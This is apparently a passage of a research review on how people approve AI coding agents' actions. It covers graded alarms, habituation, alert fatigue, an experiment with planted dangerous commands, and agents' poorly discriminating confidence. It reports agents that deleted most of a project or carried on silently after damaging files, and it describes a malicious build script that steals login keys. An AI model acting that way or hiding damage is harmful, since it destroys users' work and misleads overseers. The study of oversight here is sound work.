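Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, found such a benefit. Their 60 participants did a tracking task while checking photographs from a group of drones for threats. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An automated detector sounded an alert when it found a threat, and participants could report the threat at once or switch screens to look for themselves.

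Each participant learned one of three things about the detector: how often it was right overall, how often it was right when it gave an alert and when it did not, or what share of threats and of clear scenes it identified correctly. Most people find it hard to work out from these shares how often an alert is right, because that also depends on how common threats are.

Information about the detector's reliability had no significant effect on how accurately participants detected threats, but it did affect how often they left the detector unchecked when it was silent. When silent, the less reliable version was right 92% of the time and the more reliable version 97%. Participants who knew these figures left the silent detector unchecked 84% of the time with the less reliable version and 91% with the more reliable one. These shares were 47% and 80% for participants who knew the detector's overall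 record, and 38% and 60% for those who knew its rates for threats and clear scenes. This last group switched screens more than necessary and had the worst tracking scores and the lowest combined scores.

So the benefit appeared mainly in the task that had no automated help. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that likelihood information is better than none, because every participant had some. The figures also stayed the same through a block of 50 trials, so they distinguished alerts from silences but not one alert from another, which a true confidence cue would do.

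Price did include a group with no confidence display in her second study, and none of the groups that saw a display did better. She asked 100 young adults to pick the best prescription-drug insurance plan from a table of 15, with 45 seconds for each choice. An automated aid suggested a plan, and participants could agree, disagree, or first "peek" at a short list of alternatives. Four groups saw the aid's confidence, each in one of the formats from her first study, and the fifth did not. The type of display made no difference to trust, accuracy or speed.

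In Price's trials with a confidence level of 25%, 50% or 75%, participants chose the right plan about as often without a confidence display as with one. The groups with displays did so about 67%, 77% and 81% of the time, respectively, and the group without a display did so 67%, 78% and 79% of the time. This may be because the table held all the information participants needed to check for themselves whether the suggested plan met the criteria.

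The confidence level was misleading in half of the trials, because the aid was right 67% of the time whatever the display showed. Participants were less willing to agree with the aid when the display showed 25% than when it showed 50%, and Price concludes that the low figure made them distrust good advice. Her comparison group, which saw no confidence display, casts doubt on this. On a scale from 1 (immediate disagreement) to 4 (immediate agreement), people with a display averaged 2.6 in the 25% trials and 3.4 in the 50% trials, while people without one averaged 2.8 and 3.5 in the same trials. Some other difference between the trials, perhaps in how hard the choices were, probably caused most of the gap.

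Studies of simpler tasks have also found no benefit from confidence cues. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019) in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid showed the strength of its evidence as a numerical rating, odds such as 39:1, or a percentage, but none of these formats helped people use its advice better. Du and colleagues mention a similar result by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), who marked sonar signals with rings to show how likely each was to be a target.

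However, the format of a confidence cue can matter. Du and colleagues also describe a simulated combat task in which Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed participants how likely an aid's identification of a soldier was to be right. Participants told friend from foe better when this likelihood was part of the main display than when it was shown separately.

Participants in the studies by Price and by Tatasciore and colleagues had a single task and could inspect all the evidence, so the cue gave them little extra information. Du's participants had to leave one task to check the other, so it was useful to know when a check was unnecessary. A developer who approves an agent's actions while fixing a bug in another window is closer to Du's participants, while one who watches a single agent and reads every command is closer to those in the other studies.

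### Building the likelihood into the alarm

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has two or more levels that show how likely a real problem is, so the confidence cue is part of the alert. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested a four-level version, using colours or speech, on people who also had a tracking task. According to the summary in Colcombe's *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (2006), grading the alarm made no difference to tracking, but it helped people respond to the alarms when tracking was difficult.

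The effect was larger in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005). Thirty students worked on tracking and fuel-management tasks for half an hour while engine alarms went off on a second screen. Each session had 100 alarms, of which 18 were genuine. At each alarm, the students could carry on with their main tasks or stop to look up the state of the engines. In one session, all the alarms looked and sounded alike. In the other, 84 were yellow "WARNING" alarms with a low tone, of which 4 were genuine, and 16 were red "DANGER" alarms with a high tone, of which 14 were genuine.

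| Alarms that students checked | Ordinary alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 54% | 37% |
| Genuine alarms | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms | 54% | 27% |

With graded alarms the students checked less often and found more. Their sensitivity (d′) in choosing which alarms to check works out at about 0.05 with the ordinary alarm and 1.45 with the graded one. The labels in Tatasciore's experiment produced no such rise. The graded alarm's colour and tone were the only evidence available before checking, so with the ordinary alarm the students could only guess which alarms were worth checking. The experiment mainly measured whether the students checked, though, not whether they then made the right decision about the engine.

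Grading alarms by likelihood helps only if people have reason to ignore some of them. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, gave 40 people similar tasks and varied how common engine trouble was. When the probability of trouble was 10%, graded alarms raised accuracy in choosing which alarms to check from 0.51 to 0.77, without changing response bias. When it was 90%, people checked nearly every alarm, graded or not, and scored 0.50 with both kinds. If harmful actions are rare, an agent's permission prompts resemble the 10% condition, where grading helped.

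Tatasciore and colleagues also cite Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), who reported positive results with graded alarms, and note that participants in that research had a second task without automation. According to Du and colleagues, that research also found that the alarm mainly helped participants manage their attention, which benefited the task without automation.

Confidence cues do not always help people who have a second task. In four experiments, Colcombe asked pilots to do a tracking task or mental arithmetic while watching a cockpit display for aircraft that would pass too close. The ordinary alert marked a conflict in red or with the spoken word "conflict". The graded alert added a middle level, shown in orange or spoken as "traffic". Colcombe expected pilots to protect their other task by finishing what they were doing before they dealt with a middle-level alert.

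In the second experiment, the pilots did delay, taking 12.9 seconds to respond to conflicts marked with the middle level, compared with 9.8 seconds for the same conflicts under the ordinary alert. But graded alerts did not improve performance on their other task in any of the four experiments, and in the first they made tracking slightly worse. Accuracy in spotting conflicts improved in one experiment, only with spoken alerts, and got worse in another when tracking was difficult.

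Colcombe suggests that the judgement may have been too simple for the extra information to help, since pilots could see on the display whether the aircraft were on course to come too close. Her graded system was also less useful than Bustamante's for two reasons. Half of the middle-level events were conflicts and half were not, so an orange alert gave pilots no reason to favour either answer. The middle level also added alerts for aircraft that the ordinary system would not have flagged, whereas Bustamante and Bliss sorted the same 100 alarms into two kinds. In Colcombe's first experiment, pilots received 55 alerts for every 80 aircraft with the graded system, compared with 46 with the ordinary one.

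In another recent experiment, the value of graded labels depended on the detector's accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 graduate students to search X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, with nine seconds for each image. A detector labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" between the two. Different groups worked with detectors that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

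At 70% and 80%, Zhou found no significant difference between the two kinds of alarm. At 90%, students did better with the ordinary alarm. With the graded one, they did worse than the detector would have done alone, with an average d′ of 1.87 compared with 2.56. The milder messages may have led them to overrule a detector that was usually right. However, each group had only six students, so the result is weak evidence for any particular threshold. In interviews, students with the 70% detector said they wanted more information from it, while those with the 90% detector were happy to follow its advice.

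### Whether an alert withstands workload better

Workload should interfere less with a cue inside an alert than with one that people have to look up, because the alert has already interrupted them. Bustamante and Bliss found some support for this. When workload was high, students checked fewer alarms overall, but the advantage of graded alarms for noticing genuine problems was larger. The students could hear whether an alarm was serious without turning to the second screen. The benefit that Sorkin and colleagues found also appeared when tracking was difficult.

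In Colcombe's second experiment, by contrast, graded alerts made the pilots less accurate as tracking became harder, and those that relied on colour also made them slower to respond. An extra alert level gives people one more thing to interpret, and a busy person may not have the attention to spare.

A separate display can also remain useful when workload is high, as McGuirl and Sarter's seems to have done. None of these experiments compared the same cue inside the alert and on a separate display at different workloads, so it is plausible but unproven that the cue works better inside the alert.

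A confidence flag in a permission prompt is much like a graded alarm, since the prompt interrupts the reviewer anyway and the flag only adds information. The two differ when the cue suggests that nothing is wrong. A person can ignore a low-level alarm and keep working, but a permission prompt needs an answer, and the nearest equivalent to ignoring it is to approve the action unread. In Bustamante's experiment, 4 of the 18 genuine problems came with a yellow alarm. A reviewer who read only the actions flagged as doubtful would approve every harmful action for which the agent's confidence was high.

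A flag's value also depends on how well its levels separate good actions from bad ones. Bustamante's red alarms were about 18 times as likely to be genuine as the yellow ones, and they changed what people found. In Tatasciore's experiment, advice labelled doubtful was only four times as likely to be wrong as advice labelled confident, and people with the labels did no better than people without them. Neither experiment involved approving a language model's actions, and a model's stated confidence may separate right from wrong less well than the cues in either experiment.

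## How repeated approval becomes automatic, and what it misses

A confidence flag in a permission prompt can only help someone who reads the prompt. Claude Code users approve 97% of their prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93% and does not explain the difference. It infers that many users approve prompts by reflex, which is probably true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. The reason people stop reading also matters, because a flag would help with some causes and do little about others.

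### What an approval rate can show

When nearly all proposed actions are safe, a careful reviewer should approve most of them, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching the harmful ones. Suppose one action in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who refuses that action and two harmless ones approves 97%, and so does a reviewer who refuses three harmless actions and approves the harmful one.

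Anthropic compares this figure with the 39% of Claude Code's plans that users reject when asked for approval, which is 13 times the rate at which they refuse single actions. These users clearly don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because it is incomplete or takes an approach they dislike, and rejecting it is the ordinary way to get a better one. They seldom have such reasons to refuse a request to run the tests. The comparison shows that people push back when they can read a proposal easily and want to change something in it, but not how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

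Some users have also told the program to stop asking about routine commands, so the prompts they still see should include a larger share worth refusing. Others have switched prompts off entirely, which excludes them from the 97%, and they may well be the people who would have approved everything. Both effects should lower the approval rate, so the fact that it is still 97% gives Anthropic's interpretation some support.

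Researchers need to know which actions were harmful to find out whether people are reading the approval prompts, and the surest way is to plant harmful actions, as Anthropic has done. The results are easier to interpret alongside older research on four things that can make people stop checking: repetition, the rarity of harm, too many false alarms, and prompts with too little information.

### The same prompt again

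Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues deliberately induced it in people recruited online (*Your Attention Please*, 2013). Participants answered the same pop-up dialog many times while one of its fields contained nothing relevant to their decision. The researchers then put information in that field that participants needed to choose correctly. Only 14% of participants noticed the change immediately, according to a later summary in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017).

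That experiment had no group with little exposure to the dialog, so it couldn't show how much of the failure came from repetition. The same team added such a group in a second experiment, reported in *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014). With an ordinary dialog, people who had seen more repetitions were a third as likely to respond to the change as those who had seen fewer.

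Vance and colleagues measured the loss of attention more directly. On five consecutive days, fifteen people spent half an hour in a brain scanner looking at images of security warnings while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Half of the 40 warnings looked the same every time and appeared four times a day. Brain activity and eye fixations dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further over the week, with a partial recovery overnight. The researchers conclude that habituation is an automatic response of the nervous system rather than wilful carelessness. Because the participants had nothing at stake, the experiment does not show how many bad decisions result from this loss of attention.

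Changing a warning's appearance slows this process. The other 20 warnings changed between showings, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom, and held attention better all week. Making people interact with the important text seems to work even better. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' first study, some dialogs made people retype the text or sweep the mouse across it before they could choose the risky option. In their second study, two designs that forced people to interact with the text worked as well after many repetitions as after few.

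A confidence flag that sits in the same corner of every prompt would become familiar and easy to overlook. Developers would be more likely to notice a flag that appeared rarely and changed how the prompt looked. Forcing a developer to retype part of the command would be intolerable for 100 prompts, but it might be reasonable for a few.

The best long-term record of people approving agents' work comes from code review. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on the code-sharing site GitHub over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth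 of the reviews to the last. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to cut back on comments.

The same reviewers appear at both ends of this comparison, so a change in who was reviewing can't explain the result. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise over those months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about everything. However, the agents' makers updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. The result could therefore reflect growing inattention to agents' code, or growing trust that was deserved because the code had improved.

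In a follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined about 10,000 comments from the same reviewers for signs of declining care. They found no steady decline in the range of vocabulary, references to particular pieces of code, or requests for changes. The reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before. This pattern could come from reviewers sensibly saving effort as easily as from habituation.

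### When harm is rare

Even someone who reads every prompt will tend to miss harmful actions if there are very few of them. The previous section's rule for making as few mistakes as possible shows why, because the threshold for refusing rises as harmful actions become rarer. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the rule gives these results:

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
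|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally perceptive. They differ only in response bias, and the difference comes from counting both kinds of mistake equally. Equal weighting makes little sense when refusing a harmless action causes a moment's delay and allowing a harmful one can delete a database. If letting a harmful action through were 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the 1% reviewer should go back to catching 84% of harmful actions, which would mean refusing about one harmless action in six. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all the actions they see, so they are either much better judges than this reviewer or far more willing to risk letting a harmful action through.

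The experiments described earlier offer only weak support. Every pilot missed the rare equipment failure in McGuirl and Sarter's simulator, but the failure may have been hard to see, and the experiment had no condition in which it happened often.

In theory, rarity is also the problem that a confidence flag addresses best. The flag in the first section's example marks 80% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, so if one action in 100 is harmful, about one flagged action in 13 is. The same reviewer, adjusting the threshold to match, would refuse about 40% of the harmful actions that are flagged and 2% of those that aren't, raising the share of harmful actions caught from 10% to about 32%. This assumes that the flag tells the reviewer something the prompt doesn't, and that the reviewer is still reading.

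### Warnings that are nearly always false

A permission prompt is a kind of alarm. If one in 100 actions that need approval is harmful, 99 in 100 prompts are false alarms. Hospitals and clinics have long dealt with alarms that are mostly false. A clinician who overrides an alert continues as planned, so overriding an alert corresponds to approving an agent's action.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

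Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who received more than the median number of reminders per visit accepted about 16% of them, compared with about 27% for those who received fewer.

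Ancker and colleagues examined whether this reflected an overload of uninformative alerts or simple desensitisation, which is close to what warning researchers call habituation. If it were desensitisation, clinicians should have responded best to a new reminder in its first months and then less and less. Of the six new reminders with enough data to test this, only a flu-vaccine reminder showed that pattern, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The number of patients a clinician saw also made no clear difference.

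This seems to contradict the experiments with dialogs, where attention faded within minutes. But a new reminder may not seem new to someone who already gets thousands a year in the same format. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that their clinicians had seen so many alerts that further desensitisation might not show up. They also cite a trial in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

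The study has other limits. It compares clinicians who differed in many ways, and the researchers counted repeated alerts as uninformative without checking them. They also could not tell which overrides were mistakes. Clinicians often have good reason to override an alert, just as developers usually have good reason to approve a test run.

People can perform better overall with an alert system that gives more false alarms if it also misses less. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) used the cockpit task from Colcombe's dissertation to compare two settings of the conflict alert. For every 80 aircraft, one setting produced ten false alerts and ten misses, and the other produced 16 false alerts and four misses. Pilots complied less with the second setting, an effect often called "cry wolf", but did better at both spotting conflicts and tracking.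 When an alert system seldom misses anything, people can ignore the display while the alert is silent.

In that experiment, however, only 16 of the second setting's 58 alerts were false. A far larger share of permission prompts are false alarms, and the person can't keep working while a prompt is on the screen. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. A developer who did this would look closely at one prompt in 100.

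People ignore bad alarms and may eventually switch them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews research on wearable patient monitors. Of the 48 studies it covers that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated a patient's decline, and in some hospitals they switched the alarms off.

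### Commands that hide their effects

Some prompts give too little information for even a fresh, attentive and suspicious reviewer to judge the action. Wang and colleagues compared what different approval systems show the user and found that most prompts in production systems display a raw command on a single line, the least informative form. Users get the most information from plans and from diffs, which show the lines a file edit would add and remove. This may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands.

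*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a typical approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option to get one word changed would also approve later edits of the same form.

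Other commands, like `python3 setup.py` in the first section, contain nothing suspicious. The same paper describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, the normal way to compile a Rust program, on a project that depends on a malicious package. The prompt shows only `cargo build`, but the package's build script reads the user's private login key and changes their shell settings.

According to the expected-value account of attention, people have less reason to read opaque prompts, however common harmful actions are, because reading them is less likely to reveal anything that changes the decision. Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that opacity alone can lead to many mistaken approvals. Volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests, although bad requests were common and a dozen decisions left little time for tiredness or distrust to build up.

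A confidence flag would help the reviewer of a `cargo build` command only if the agent had reason to suspect the package. In 68% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that doesn't notice the damage probably wouldn't have flagged the command beforehand.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published its experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands.

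The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, from which the rest of the table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost no protection beyond auto mode. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If either a tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than auto mode's alone. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that a machine flagged as uncertain, but this experiment didn't test that.

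The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50.

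Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose where to place the command. Random placement would make the decline more convincing but not conclusive, because a tester who finished after 30 prompts could never see a dangerous command at the 51st. A better test would assign each person a position in advance and keep everyone working until they reached it.

Whatever caused most of the misses was already present early in the session. Had everyone refused at the early rate of 17%, the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and roughly five in six would still have got through. Habits from earlier work with agents could be responsible, much as Ancker's clinicians seem to have ignored new reminders from the start. The rarity of danger could also be responsible, since every prompt up to that point had presumably been harmless. Difficulty understanding the commands is a less likely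 explanation if they were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says, but the article gives no examples of them.

The setting may also have contributed, since the testers had no files of their own to lose and were being paid to finish a task. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) describe a banking experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which two-thirds of participants playing a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with one-third of those who used their own passwords. Anthropic's testers might similarly have been more careful with their own projects. But they also knew that someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful.

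Anthropic was testing its own product, in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for sampling error to explain. But Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the catch rates alone can't show how well people or auto mode told dangerous commands from safe ones. (The evidence on auto mode's other errors comes in a later section.)

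Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, readily accepts the main conclusion in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a post that borrows Anthropic's title. He agrees that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not stay safe. He also points out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He asks for independent confirmation of a different set of Anthropic's results, on hidden instructions planted by attackers.

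People have done much better in other experiments. Yan had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse each of 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| | Yan, approving each action | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 7 of 18 | Half | One per session |
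| Bad actions refused | 60% | 45% | 14% |
| Good actions refused | 6% | 8% | Not reported |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.8 | 1.3 | About 0.8, if testers refused 3% of good actions |

The 3% in the last column is the refusal rate of Claude Code's actual users, so that estimate of d′ is only a rough guide. Yan's participants had the advantages of reading plain descriptions instead of commands, making only 18 decisions, and seeing bad actions often. They spent about eight seconds on each action. Nearly a third of the bad actions they approved were calls to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which looked helpful. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved the call. They refused 68% of the other bad actions.

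The three experiments differ in too many ways to show which advantage mattered most, but they do show that human reviewers can exceed a catch rate of 14%.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users have stopped answering some or all approval prompts by writing allow-rules, which let an agent program run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

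Other users turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These choices are better evidence of disengagement than the approval rate. Approving a harmless test run is not a mistake, but allowing every Python command also approves the harmful ones in advance. Some users may have good reason to do this, for instance if they run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. A confidence flag in the approval prompt would not help the others, because they would no longer see the prompt.

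For the study of agents and files, researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub and social media. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. The researchers traced each report to one or more causes in the model, the program around it, or the user's review.

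Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with six reports involving both. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Of the incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused losses that nobody could fully reverse.

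In this collection, missing prompts were a more common problem than uninformative ones. The researchers say users switch prompts off because there are so many of them, sometimes hundreds per session. That is plausible, but the reports can't establish it or show how risky it is to work without prompts, because they include only cases in which something went wrong or could have. The classification also has no category for users who approved a clear prompt without reading it, and people who lose files that way may be less likely to post about it.

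### How developers describe their own approvals

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of developers, published in October 2026, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. About a fifth said they approve requests by default. Yet 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so some respondents may have been describing what they intend to do rather than what they do.

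The 18 interviews give a better idea of the reasons. One developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". That sounds like habituation, though it could equally be a reasonable conclusion from experience. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and only test whether the result ran. Three interviewees paid less attention because they worked in a controlled environment that limited the damage the agent could do, which may have been reasonable.

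Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some types of action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Many developers apparently focus on checking the code and see the actions as steps toward producing it.

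Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Some other difference between the groups may explain it, since knowing about the risks is unlikely to make anyone careless. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, so scrutiny may be weakest where agents do the most on their own.

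Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve requests without scrutiny for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. They may be more careful people, or looking at concrete changes may make it easier to notice when a request is out of place. The survey can't separate these explanations, but the second would fit the high rejection rate for plans, which also give the reader something definite to judge.

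Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions which actions to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn, based on their interviews, that if many of those decisions were clicks made out of habit or under a deadline, such a system would learn to approve the kinds of requests the user had stopped reading.

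## Whether an agent's confidence flag is informative enough to read

Approving prompts unread can be sensible, because reading them takes time and usually doesn't change the decision. A confidence flag could help by showing which few prompts are worth reading, but only if agents are less confident about their bad actions than about their good ones. In many tests from 2025 and 2026 the difference was small, and in a few the agents were more confident about their bad actions.

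### When a prompt is worth reading

The expected-value rule for glances at a display also applies to permission prompts. Reading a prompt pays when

p × k × L > t,

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, k is the reviewer's catch rate when reading, L is the loss that a harmful action would cause, and t is the time that reading takes. Without a flag, p is simply the prevalence. L and t need the same unit, so it is convenient to count both in the reviewer's time.

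Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The reviewer spends 20 seconds on each prompt and catches 80% of the harmful actions they read. Reading is worthwhile if the harm from one such action is equivalent to more than 20 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = 2,500 seconds of the reviewer's time, or about 42 minutes. Suppose also that a flag marks 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 5% of the 990 harmless ones.

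| Actions | Number | Harmful | Share harmful | Reading pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without a flag | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 42 minutes |
| Flagged | about 58 | 8 | 14% | 3 minutes |
| Unflagged | about 942 | 2 | 0.2% | 3.3 hours |

With the flag, a reviewer should read only the 58 marked prompts, whether a harmful action would waste half an hour or two hours. Without it, the reviewer should read nothing in the first case and all 1,000 prompts in the second. The flag doesn't change the best policy when a harmful action would waste less than 3 minutes or more than 3.3 hours, so a command that could destroy a week's work deserves reading whether or not it is flagged.

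Reading only the flagged prompts takes 19 minutes, compared with 5.6 hours for all 1,000, and stops an average of 6.4 harmful actions instead of 8.

The rule leaves out the downside of refusing harmless actions, and it assumes that reading can reveal the harm. For an opaque command such as `cargo build`, k is close to zero.

### How well a flag has to discriminate

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that actions marked 80% turn out right 80% of the time. It discriminates if it is higher for right actions than for wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which prompts to read.

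Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into confidence bands and averaging the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across the bands. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero. They usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

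A flag depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its wrong actions from its correct ones. Designers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the confidence scores, but rescaling doesn't change which actions look most doubtful. In the bell-curve model, the flag in the worked example has a d′ of about 2.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96. The best practical method in the studies below reached about 0.89, and most methods scored far lower.

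### Asking the agent

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to give it the record of its work so far and ask for a number. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this at the end of each task, asking for a score from 0 to 100. They argue that self-assessment is the only method available to people who use frontier models through standard interfaces, because the alternatives need access to the model's internals, labelled training data, or a second model, which adds delay and cost.

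Stated confidence tends to be too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. For each task, one copy of the model wrote the code and another estimated the chance of success, before the work began and after seeing the finished code. In another version, the researchers told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

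| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted from the finished code | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before any code was written than after they saw it. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence. In one case, the model's estimate rose from 45% to 82% after it saw code that looked sound but failed.

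Looking for bugs made all the models less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so it improved calibration without helping to identify the bad code. Simply rescaling the ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error far more, from 0.42 to 0.01. For the other two models, the estimates fell further for failures than for successes. A useful flag requires this difference, but the evidence for it was weak.

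The researchers also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. A flag triggered by falling confidence would therefore have reflected how far the task had progressed more than whether it was going to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a different pattern on an easier set of programming tasks, with an estimate after every tool call. Discrimination improved step by step for all but one of the OpenAI models. For Claude models it improved and then fell below its starting level, because the Sonnet models gradually became more confident on tasks they went on to fail.

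Newer models have become better calibrated without a matching gain in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 research tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, keeping only a model's most confident answers modestly raised accuracy for only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

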